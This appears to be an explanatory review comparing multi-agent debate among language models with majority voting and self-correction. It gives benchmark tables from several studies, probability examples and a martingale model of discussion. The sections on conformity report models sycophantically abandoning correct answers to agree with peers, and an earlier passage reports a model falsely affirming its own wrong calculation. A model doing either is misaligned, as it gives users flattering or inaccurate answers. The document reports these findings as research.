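Du and colleagues ran tests on six tasks, most with a hundred questions. Besides a single answer from one model, they tested reflection, in which one model criticises and revises its own work. On three tasks they also tested a majority vote among copies that did not see each other's answers.

| Task | Single answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
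| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Choosing a chess move (score from the chess program Stockfish) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | Not run | 73.8% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | Not run | 71.1% |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | 38.8% | Not run | 45.2% |

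Discussion scored highest on every task. On arithmetic, accuracy rose further with more copies of the model, and with more rounds up to about four. Combining different models also seemed to help, though the test had only 20 word problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to error correction, in which the copies criticise each other's reasoning and so can do more than amplify a right answer that was already present. The arithmetic result supports this, since voting gained 2 points over a single answer and discussion gained nearly 15. The word-problem result is less clear, because discussion beat voting by four questions in a hundred, about the margin of error on either figure.

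The biographies are weaker evidence than they look. Du and colleagues report that copies tend to drop facts on which they disagree, which should remove inventions. But ChatGPT graded each biography against a list of known facts, and they acknowledge that this method would miss inventions the list doesn't cover. In one exchange about Stephen Bourne, who wrote the Bourne shell for Unix, one copy wrongly credited him with a later program, bash, as well, and the other copy then added the mistake to its own biography.

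### Telling one model to disagree

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that reflection fails once a model is confident in an answer, because the model stops producing new ideas about the question, even if the answer is wrong. They call this degeneration of thought. In one of their questions, a small circle rolls once around a circle three times as wide, and the model has to work out how many times the small circle turns. The model answered 3, then reflected that it had understood the problem, used the correct formula and calculated correctly. The answer is 4, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn.

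Their remedy is to have an "affirmative" model answer first, then instruct a "negative" model to dispute that answer and give its own. A third model moderates, ending the exchange if it judges that the two have found the solution and otherwise picking an answer after three rounds. This resembles adversarial debate, but neither side is rewarded for winning. The opening prompt gives both the same objective, finding the correct answer, and lets them agree on some points.

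For example, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3. The affirmative side averages the two speeds and gets 2. The negative side objects that average speed is total distance divided by total time. If the hill is *d* metres long, she covers 2*d* metres in *d* + *d*/3 seconds, so her average speed is 1.5 metres per second.

Liang and colleagues collected 200 questions of this kind, where the obvious answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right alone, 27.5% with reflection, 29.5% with a vote over several attempts and 37.0% with the moderated exchange. GPT-4, a stronger model, got 51.0% with a single answer. The researchers also tested Chinese sentences that a literal translation gets wrong, such as one in which an army "eats up" an enemy division. On sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated GPT-3.5's translations 3.14 out of 5 when it worked alone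 and 3.78 with the exchange, above GPT-4's 3.41. Gains on the other kinds of ambiguity were smaller.

They credit diversity of approach. By their measure, the two sides' translations differed far more (49.7) than a model's first draft differed from its own revision (19.3). Much of that gap follows from the instruction, since a model told to disagree will write something different. The drop in translations that violated common sense, from 29.0% to 24.8%, is more informative.

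Telling models to disagree should help most when their first answer is usually wrong, and Liang and colleagues chose tests where it is. They also found gains on more ordinary problems. Compared with a single model reasoning step by step, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.8% on grade-school mathematics and from 56.4% to 65.2% on questions about dates. But translations got worse when the prompt required the two sides to disagree on every point, and also when the experimenters forced the exchange to continue after the moderator would have stopped it.

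### A round table of different models

Copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to have the same blind spots. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) therefore brings together three different models: ChatGPT, Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the next round, each model sees all the responses, grouped by answer, and may revise its own. As examples of successful persuasion, the prompt also includes a few questions that one of the other models first got wrong, each with a human explanation that led that model to correct its answer. The discussion ends when all three models agree, or after three rounds.

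The final vote gives more weight to confident answers. Language models' stated confidence is almost always high, so Chen, Saha and Bansal rescale it to widen the differences. A confidence of 0.95 counts as 0.8 of a vote, while 0.7 counts as only 0.3. One "yes" at 0.95 therefore beats two "no" answers at 0.7, by 0.8 to 0.6. With the original confidences as weights, the "yes" would lose by 1.4 to 0.95.

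They compared the round table with several other methods, using 100 questions from each test. StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA need everyday knowledge, and AQuA consists of algebra problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | ChatGPT, one answer | ChatGPT, vote | Three ChatGPT copies in discussion | Claude 2, one answer | Round table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 67.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 73.7 | 79.0 |
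| CommonsenseQA | 66.0 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 66.7 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 73.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| AQuA | 44.7 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Date understanding | 67.7 | 69.3 | 68.0 | 78.7 | 86.7 |

Results on the full StrategyQA and date tests were similar, so the small samples don't explain the gains there.

Chen, Saha and Bansal attribute the gains from discussion to the models' different knowledge, which lets them correct each other. When they used ChatGPT for all three models, accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 79.0% to 72.2%. Removing the confidence scores instead lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, nevertheless describes the experiments as showing the value of the confidence-weighted vote.

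The round-by-round figures for StrategyQA are the best early evidence that discussion itself helps. Before the three models had read each other's responses, their weighted vote was right 74.3% of the time, barely better than Claude 2 alone. After two rounds of discussion, the same models with the same voting rule reached 79.0%. Some of this gain may come from the human explanations in the prompt, because without them the final figure was 74.5%. But the date questions had no such explanations, and the round table still beat Claude 2 on them by 8 points.

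Later work supports the idea that different models can complement each other. Chen, Niu and colleagues studied pairs of models checking text for errors and calculated how far mistakes would fall if a pair got every case right that either model got right alone. If each model misses 30 cases out of 100, and 15 of those are the same, the pair misses only those 15, half as many as either model alone. Across their pairs and tasks, the reduction ranged from 18% to 77%. This is an upper limit, because a real group also has to work out which member is right. When the pairs held a discussion aimed at consensus, they performed close to the average of the two models, and they beat the better one only when the two were about equally good.

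### What the early comparisons controlled for

Du and colleagues used the same model and starting prompt for every method, so their gains can't come from a stronger model or a better-worded question. But they didn't equalise computation. Discussion among three copies takes six calls, compared with three for a vote among three copies and one for a single answer, and the later calls in a discussion also include more text. They left out the vote on the three factual tasks because the responses were hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but the exam questions had four lettered options, so they could have counted how many copies chose each one.

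Liang and colleagues report that their exchange generated 2.46 times as many tokens as one step-by-step answer. They describe the vote they compared it with only as sampling "multiple responses". Their general setting was temperature 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If they used that setting for the vote too, the responses being voted on would have been nearly identical.

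Chen, Saha and Bansal came closest to matching the budgets. They gave the vote as many calls as the round table used on average, and in a further test gave it nine, the most the round table could use. With nine calls, the vote roughly matched the round table on GSM8K, at 85.7% to 85.3%, but scored lower on the other four tests. However, every vote came from ChatGPT, while the round table included Claude 2, whose single answers scored over 9 points higher than ChatGPT's vote on the date questions. A fairer comparison would have been a vote over nine answers from all three models, with no discussion.

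A single answer is too weak a baseline for judging discussion because extra attempts help even when no model reads another's work. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each independent attempt at a yes-or-no question, the majority of three attempts is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Real attempts by one model share some mistakes, which usually reduces the gain, but it can still be large. On AQuA, ChatGPT scored 44.7% with a single answer, 60.3% with a vote and 65.3% with discussion among three copies, so discussion gained over 20 points on a single answer but 5 on a vote. On StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, discussion did worse than the vote.

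## The case for independent answers and a majority vote

On AQuA, voting alone gave ChatGPT about three quarters of the gain it got from discussion. Several researchers think that, in general, discussion does well mostly because it produces several answers, and several answers beat one whether or not the models exchange them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) make the strongest version of this claim in *Debate or Vote*, attributing essentially all of the gain to majority voting.

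If they are right, voting is the better default. The attempts can run at the same time, none needs a transcript of the others, and no model can abandon a correct answer because of another's argument.

### How a vote amplifies a small edge

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, and each attempt is independent of the rest. A majority of five attempts is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

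10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If each independent attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of five attempts has about a 68% chance, and a vote of nine has about a 73% chance. When each attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
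|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% |

The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect for juries in 1785. With more than two options, the right answer needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. If the model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a vote among five attempts is right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

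Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided the right answer is each voter's most likely answer. Their lower bound on that chance is too loose to be much use for small groups. For nine voters who are each right 60% of the time, the bound is 16%, while the actual chance is 73%.

### Errors the attempts share

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being right and that a mistake on one attempt doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. A model's average score doesn't show how far this is from true. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of nine attempts is almost always right on the first half but right only about 10% of the time on the second. Its overall accuracy is about 55%, compared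 with 60% for a single attempt, and with more attempts it would fall toward 50%.

This happens because voting pushes the result on each question towards the answer the model gives most often. That removes occasional slips, such as an addition that goes wrong one time in five, but it also entrenches misconceptions. In the chemistry example, 29 of model B's 40 attempts apply the umbrella rule, and another thousand attempts would only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

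Mixing models helps if they miss different questions. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If all three miss the same questions, the majority is wrong on 20%, the same as a single model.

Shared errors are as much a problem for discussion as for voting, because both start from the same answers. If no copy thinks of the carboxylate in the first round, none will have a correct explanation to read. The two methods differ when only a few copies are right, because a vote discards their answers while a discussion gives them a chance to persuade the rest.

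### Early tests against stronger baselines

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first broad comparisons of multi-agent debate (MAD) with other methods. They gave GPT-3.5 seven sets of questions: three medical, and four covering everyday reasoning, counter-intuitive arithmetic, graduate-level science and chess. The discussion methods included Du and colleagues' procedure, Liang and colleagues' debate between affirmative and negative sides, and ChatEval. They compared these with self-consistency and with Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples, varies how the question is presented between attempts and combines the answers.

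No method scored highest on every test. On clinical exam questions, the best version of self-consistency scored 78% and the best version of Du and colleagues' discussion scored 73%. On US medical licensing questions, Medprompt scored 65%, discussion 64% and self-consistency 60%. Liang and colleagues designed their exchange for counter-intuitive problems, but on 50 of those it scored 52% and self-consistency scored 56%, a difference of two questions.

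Cost varied more than accuracy. On 500 everyday-reasoning questions, single answers cost $1.50 and scored 45% at best, self-consistency cost $7.50 and scored 46% at best, and ChatEval cost between about $6 and $12, depending on its settings, and scored 45% at best.

Picking each method's best version after seeing the scores favours methods with many settings to try. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose the settings for each dataset that had worked best on two other datasets of the same kind. Self-consistency and Medprompt then scored highest on the medical questions. On the non-medical questions, a single answer beat every method except self-consistency and Liang and colleagues' exchange.

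Smit and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling a model to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. In Liang and colleagues' exchange, the second model had been contradicting correct first answers, and the final answer was on average worse than the first. Setting agreement to 90% raised the exchange's accuracy on medical questions by about 15% and moved it from the worst method to the best. A low agreement setting worked better on counter-intuitive arithmetic, because the first answer to those problems is usually wrong.

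Smit and colleagues conclude that discussion may not be inherently worse than voting, only harder to tune. That is fair, but tuning it requires some knowledge of how often the first answer will be wrong. They also chose the 90% setting using 376 questions from the same medical exam set they then used to report the record score. The setting transferred to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model.

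Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* that a single model with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method on a range of reasoning tasks. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked examples. Zhang, Cui and colleagues later pointed out that the comparison used three datasets and a single-model prompt written specially for it. The result therefore shows that a carefully written prompt can replace discussion, but not that an ordinary prompt does.

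### Five methods, nine benchmarks, four models

That later paper has become a standard reference for sceptics. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran five published discussion methods with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Five of the nine benchmarks tested general knowledge, two mathematics and two programming. They adjusted each method to use about six model calls per question. The main baseline was a single call with the instruction "Let's think step by step".

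Zhang, Cui and colleagues compared each method with that baseline across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and counted a difference as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant.

| Discussion method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' discussion | 13.9% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| AgentVerse (a changing team with a verifier) | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| ChatEval | 11.1% | 61.1% | 27.8% |
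| Exchange-of-Thought (three roles, with confidence checks) | 5.6% | 36.1% | 58.3% |
| Liang and colleagues' two sides | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

Across all 180 comparisons, discussion won 16, tied 73 and lost 91, while using six times as many calls. Adding rounds or copies seldom changed the result.

Self-consistency did better still. The following figures are for GPT-4o-mini, and the last column shows the highest score among the five discussion methods on each benchmark. The programming tasks are missing because two correct programs may look too different to be counted as the same answer in a vote.

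| Benchmark | Direct answer | Step by step | Vote | Best discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.3% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1% | 62.8% | 66.3% | 62.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Standardised tests (AGIEval) | 63.9% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
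| GSM8K | 91.1% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 71.7% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 75.9% |

The majority vote wins on five of the seven benchmarks, even though discussion has five chances to win each one. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also report that voting made better use of extra tokens than discussion did.

Some of the losses to step-by-step prompting may be due to a missing instruction rather than to the exchange between models. Neither Du and colleagues' method nor ChatEval includes the instruction to reason step by step, which on MMLU raises the score by 15 points over a direct answer. In a further test, adding it improved both methods. The paper also overstates one result. Its text reports that Du and colleagues' method scored below step-by-step prompting on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but its table shows the two tied on MMLU-Pro and Du and colleagues' method ahead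 on both sets of mathematics problems.

Other researchers got a result more favorable to discussion. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), Du and colleagues' discussion method beat single answers, including step-by-step ones, for most datasets and models, while several other discussion methods did worse than single answers. So the simplest discussion method may well beat one careful answer, but beating several independent answers is harder.

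Zhang, Cui and colleagues examined individual questions to see why the methods did badly. Some methods corrected many wrong answers but also spoiled many right ones, while others did little of either. In one transcript, three copies of a model had to name the feeling of a person having fun. Two answered pleasure and one answered laughter. After reading each other's answers, the first two switched to laughter and the third switched to pleasure. The majority answer changed even though the exchange had added no information about the question.

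### What mixing two models changed

Most discussion experiments use copies of one model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues instead chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama 3.1 each time a participant had to write something. Du and colleagues' method scored an average of 74.3% across the nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, 69.9% with Llama and 76.7% with the mixture. The mixture also beat the average of the two models' scores for the three other methods tested, though with AgentVerse it did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

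They present model diversity as a remedy for discussion's poor results, but the evidence is thin. They compare mixed discussion with the average of the two models' step-by-step scores, 72.5%, which Llama's weaker scores pull down. GPT-4o-mini working alone, step by step, averages 77.0% across the nine figures they give, slightly above the best mixed discussion. The mixed discussion might catch up if the step-by-step instruction were added. The main comparison also has no vote over a mixture of answers from the same two models, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the exchange or from having a second model in the group.

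### Five first answers against a full discussion

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion more directly. They had five copies of a model answer each question and recorded the majority answer. The copies then discussed the question for two, three or five rounds, and the researchers recorded the majority again. They did this on seven benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In some discussions every copy read all the others, in some each copy read only its neighbours, and in some everything passed through a central copy.

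| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best discussion, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best discussion, five rounds | 71.6% | 67.6% |

Discussion had a larger budget than the vote. The vote needs five calls, and two further rounds of discussion among the five copies bring the total to fifteen.

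For Qwen, most of the vote's average lead over discussion comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round discussion in which every copy read all the others' answers scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the two are nearly level, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the discussion. Discussion scored higher on medical questions, formal logic and CommonsenseQA. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points without arithmetic.

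A test with three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks also found little difference between majority voting and discussion. Voting scored 99.7% on arithmetic, compared with 98.7% for discussion, and 87.2% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 87.9%. Scores this high leave little room for either method to improve accuracy.

Choi and colleagues also found a possible flaw in the earlier evidence for discussion. The program that extracts the final answer from each response can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, Qwen scored 67.0% on GSM8K by vote and 75.3% by discussion. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored higher, at 94.0% to 88.7%. Before that change, writing a second response may have given the copies another chance to state the answer in a form the program could read. The reversal makes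 Du and colleagues' own gains harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that those gains came from formatting, since Du and colleagues used a different model.

### Why the expected belief stays the same

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues build a mathematical model of a discussion and prove that the modeled discussion is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is always its current value. For example, a gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair. She may win or lose, but on average she leaves with what she brought.

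Each participant in their model has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. (Formally, the participant draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then uses them to draw an answer.) When the participant reads somebody's answer, it adds 1 to the weight for that answer.

Take weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so that the belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. The participant now reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer is right and the belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected new belief is

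0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The same holds for any number of answers. If the right answer has weight *a* out of a total weight *s*, the belief is *p* = *a*/*s*. Reading *n* answers, each right with probability *p*, adds *np* to the right answer's weight on average and *n* to the total. The expected belief is then (*a* + *np*)/(*s* + *n*). Since *a* = *ps*, this equals *p*(*s* + *n*)/(*s* + *n*), which is *p*.

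The process resembles drawing balls from an urn with 3 red and 2 blue, where each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. Any one urn may end up mostly red or mostly blue, but the average share of red across many urns stays at 60%. Likewise, a single discussion may convert everybody to the truth or to a mistake, and the theorem concerns the average over many discussions.

In this model, discussion can make the final vote slightly less accurate, even though each participant remains as reliable on average. Suppose five participants start with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and each reads all five answers, including its own. Before the exchange, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. Afterwards, they all have the same probability of answering correctly, which depends on how many of the first answers were right. It is 0.8 if all five were right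 and 0.4 if only one was. Averaged over all the possibilities, the vote is now right 66.7% of the time. Its accuracy falls because the participants are more likely to be wrong together, so the majority corrects fewer individual errors.

### What the proof assumes

The model leaves out most of what people hope for from a discussion, because its participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In Du and colleagues' cube problem, one copy's explanation persuaded two others. In the model, it would have counted as one vote against two. If correct reasoning tends to persuade better than incorrect reasoning, beliefs should drift towards the truth, and the process is no longer a martingale.

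They could equally drift the other way. The model gives right and wrong answers the same influence, but a common misconception may come with a more fluent explanation than the truth does. AI models also conform, dropping their own answers because others gave different ones. Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that models told to seek consensus lose useful disagreements this way.

The proof requires each participant's belief to equal the average belief of those it reads. This holds if all the participants are identical and everyone reads everyone. It can fail when they sit in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours, because a participant next to a lucky guesser learns something that one further away doesn't. When the participants are different models, Choi and colleagues prove only a weaker result about the group's pooled belief, which requires that everyone reads everyone and that each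 participant starts with the same total weight. They also study only discussions in which everyone writes at once. Discussions in which participants speak in turn, or through someone who summarises, could turn out differently.

As evidence for the theorem, they plot the copies' average accuracy over five rounds of discussion and describe the lines as essentially flat. For Qwen, the figures behind the plot are more mixed:

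| Task | Single answer, no discussion | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Choosing the better of two responses (HH-RLHF) | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

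Accuracy barely changed in four of these rows. On formal logic, it fell by nine points during the discussion. On arithmetic and GSM8K, the large drop came between the single answers, which the plot leaves out, and the first round. A martingale predicts no average loss, so something worse than neutral drift was happening on these three tasks. The cause may have been conformity, or it may have been the experimenters' limit of 512 tokens per response, since a copy that used up its tokens reviewing the other copies' calculations might never state its own answer.

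Choi and colleagues also tested whether discussion could be made to favour correct answers. They first used the answer key to freeze any copy's answer once it was correct. Qwen's average then rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the vote's 76.9%, so the copies do find correct answers that the majority vote misses. Their best method without an answer key was to push copies towards the previous round's majority. This raised discussion's score to 76.3%, still slightly below that of the initial vote.

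### Nine votes against nine turns

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest matched-budget test of the group, covering 23 open models from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine responses. The control was a vote over nine separate responses from the same model. Most tasks had 100 questions.

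| Task | Single answer | Discussion, nine responses | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Hardest science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Discussion scored higher than a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 5.7 on CommonsenseQA and 6.6 on MMLU, but these gains disappeared when it was compared with a majority vote over nine answers. The only significant difference between the two methods was on CommonsenseQA, where voting did better. Discussion also took 1.6 times as long as voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens were input, because each copy of the model has to process the others' responses every round.

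They also ran the comparison missing from the round-table experiment and from Zhang, Cui and colleagues' mixtures. In 80 teams of three different models, either the models discussed the question for three rounds, or each answered three times alone and the nine answers went to a vote. Voting scored 89.4% and discussion 88.4%, and the gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. Discussion often beat the team's best member by a wide margin, but voting did so more often. In these experiments, the benefit of combining different models came from pooling their answers, and discussion slightly reduced it.

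The transcripts don't fit a strict martingale, though, in which changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong would cancel out on average. A copy changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. For ten mixed teams, a three-way vote scored 84.6%. One exchange raised accuracy to 87.2%, and three more rounds added nothing. So these models did benefit from the exchange, but asking them a few more times independently worked at least as well for the same number of responses. This is a weaker claim than Choi and colleagues' theorem, and probably a better description of what happens.

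Ferreira and colleagues found faults in their own set-up that had favoured voting in one case and discussion in another. Long discussion transcripts filled the context windows of five models (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and the models then returned empty final answers, which were marked wrong. Correcting this reduced voting's lead over discussion in one comparison from 1.84 points to 0.06. On GPQA Diamond, a limit on response length had cut off some of the independent attempts in mid-calculation, which gave discussion a false lead of 3.2 points. Earlier papers that report a clear win for either method may contain similar errors.

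Discussion still beat voting in a few cases. It won by 0.4 points in teams of only strong models, and by 2.8 points on MMLU in groups of five that had two copies of their weakest member. With so many combinations tested, one or two such results could be luck, but the first at least fits the idea that a model needs some ability to tell a good argument from a bad one to benefit from discussion.

These tests cover a narrow range of discussions. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most designs have every model read every other model's full response and then take a vote, and that researchers adopted this pattern by convention without systematically comparing it with others. The tests also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because frontier models get nearly everything right on these benchmarks,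 which leaves little room for discussion to improve the results. The largest model in their pool, Llama 4 Scout, did better than its matched vote on MMLU (87% to 83%) and CommonsenseQA (91% to 89%) when its copies took on contrasting personalities. The same approach made most of the smaller models worse. The researchers call the Scout result an anecdote because it comes from one model and a hundred questions per task.

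## When discussion adds something that a vote lacks

In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, discussion corrects some answers, but their matched votes show that a few more independent attempts usually do as well. Discussion lets models share the reasons behind their answers, which a vote discards. It also shows each model the others' answers, so their mistakes are no longer independent. Discussion beats a vote only when sharing reasons improves accuracy more than losing independence reduces it.

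### How a group loses a right answer

Wynn and colleagues had groups of three models vote on their first answers, then discuss the question for two rounds and vote again. They used, from strongest to weakest, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows how many percentage points each group gained or lost through discussion, on 100 questions per benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
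|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

All ten groups tested got worse on CommonsenseQA, seven got worse on MMLU, and four got worse on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the consistent decline on CommonsenseQA is unlikely to be due to chance.

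When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. (Ferreira and colleagues later found the opposite, so discussion doesn't always have this effect.) A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group had given it. Models that kept a right answer in the first round gave it up more often in the second.

Wynn and colleagues also told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the test doesn't show what training on such a reward would do.

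It can be sensible for a model to switch to the majority's answer. Suppose three models each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. When they split two to one, the lone model is right only 30% of the time, so it should switch unless the reasons favour its own answer. Conformity is a problem because the model switches without weighing those reasons. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) attribute conformity to sycophancy, a tendency to be too agreeable, which they say can make a discussion reach consensus too early.

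*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) compares the effect of showing models each other's reasons with the effect of showing them only the answers. One round of discussion removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of this agreement also appeared when the models merely reconsidered the question or saw the others' answers without arguments, and adding the arguments made only a small further difference. An extra vote to verify the answer corrected real errors when it came before the discussion, while disagreement still gave a useful warning, but corrected none when it came afterwards.

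In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu showed mathematically that when models have similar abilities or give similar responses, discussion can converge on the majority's opinion. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that once conformity passes a threshold, the whole group can shift abruptly to a shared bias. The threshold depends on how biased the models were initially and how random their answers are.

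### Ten copies, with and without an exchange

Models in a discussion also get a second look at the question and a much longer prompt, either of which could change their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects. They ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds and took a vote at the end, under three conditions:

- Discussion: each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning.
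- Self-correction: each copy saw only its own previous answer, with the same request to reconsider.
- Unrelated reasoning: each copy read reasoning about different problems, to control for the longer prompt.

GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with larger, less common ones. MMLU-Hard consists of questions from five difficult subjects, including college physics and professional accounting.

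| Test and model | Single answer | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
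| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Discussion never beat self-correction, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. With Llama, the difference was not significant on either test. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, reading solutions to unrelated problems worked better than reading solutions to the right one, though Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic.

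Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is weaker evidence than it looks, because copies of the model could write only 350 tokens per turn. The same limit had made 82.2% of Ministral's discussion answers on MMLU-Hard unreadable, and Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 tokens for that test only.

Revising helped Qwen a great deal even without discussion. On GSM-Hard, at least one of its ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. After two revisions, discussion scored 58.8% and self-correction 61.0%. Comparing discussion only with a vote on the first answers would have made this gain look like an effect of discussion, when the copies can get it by revising their answers separately.

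In the same test, the average Qwen copy was slightly more accurate after discussion than after self-correction (56.1% compared with 54.0%), but the group's vote was slightly less accurate. Voting added only 2.7 points after discussion, for a total of 58.8%, compared with 7.0 points after self-correction, for a total of 61.0%. It helped less after discussion because the copies were more likely to be wrong together, as in Choi and colleagues' urn model.

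Agreement also became a poorer guide to accuracy. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen's copies agreed after discussion and 81.7% after self-correction, although discussion was six points less accurate. When each copy read two others instead of nine, discussion was still never more accurate than self-correction, and on GSM-Hard the rate at which copies adopted the most common answer fell only from 73.4% to 69.4%.

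### Conformity and shared mistakes

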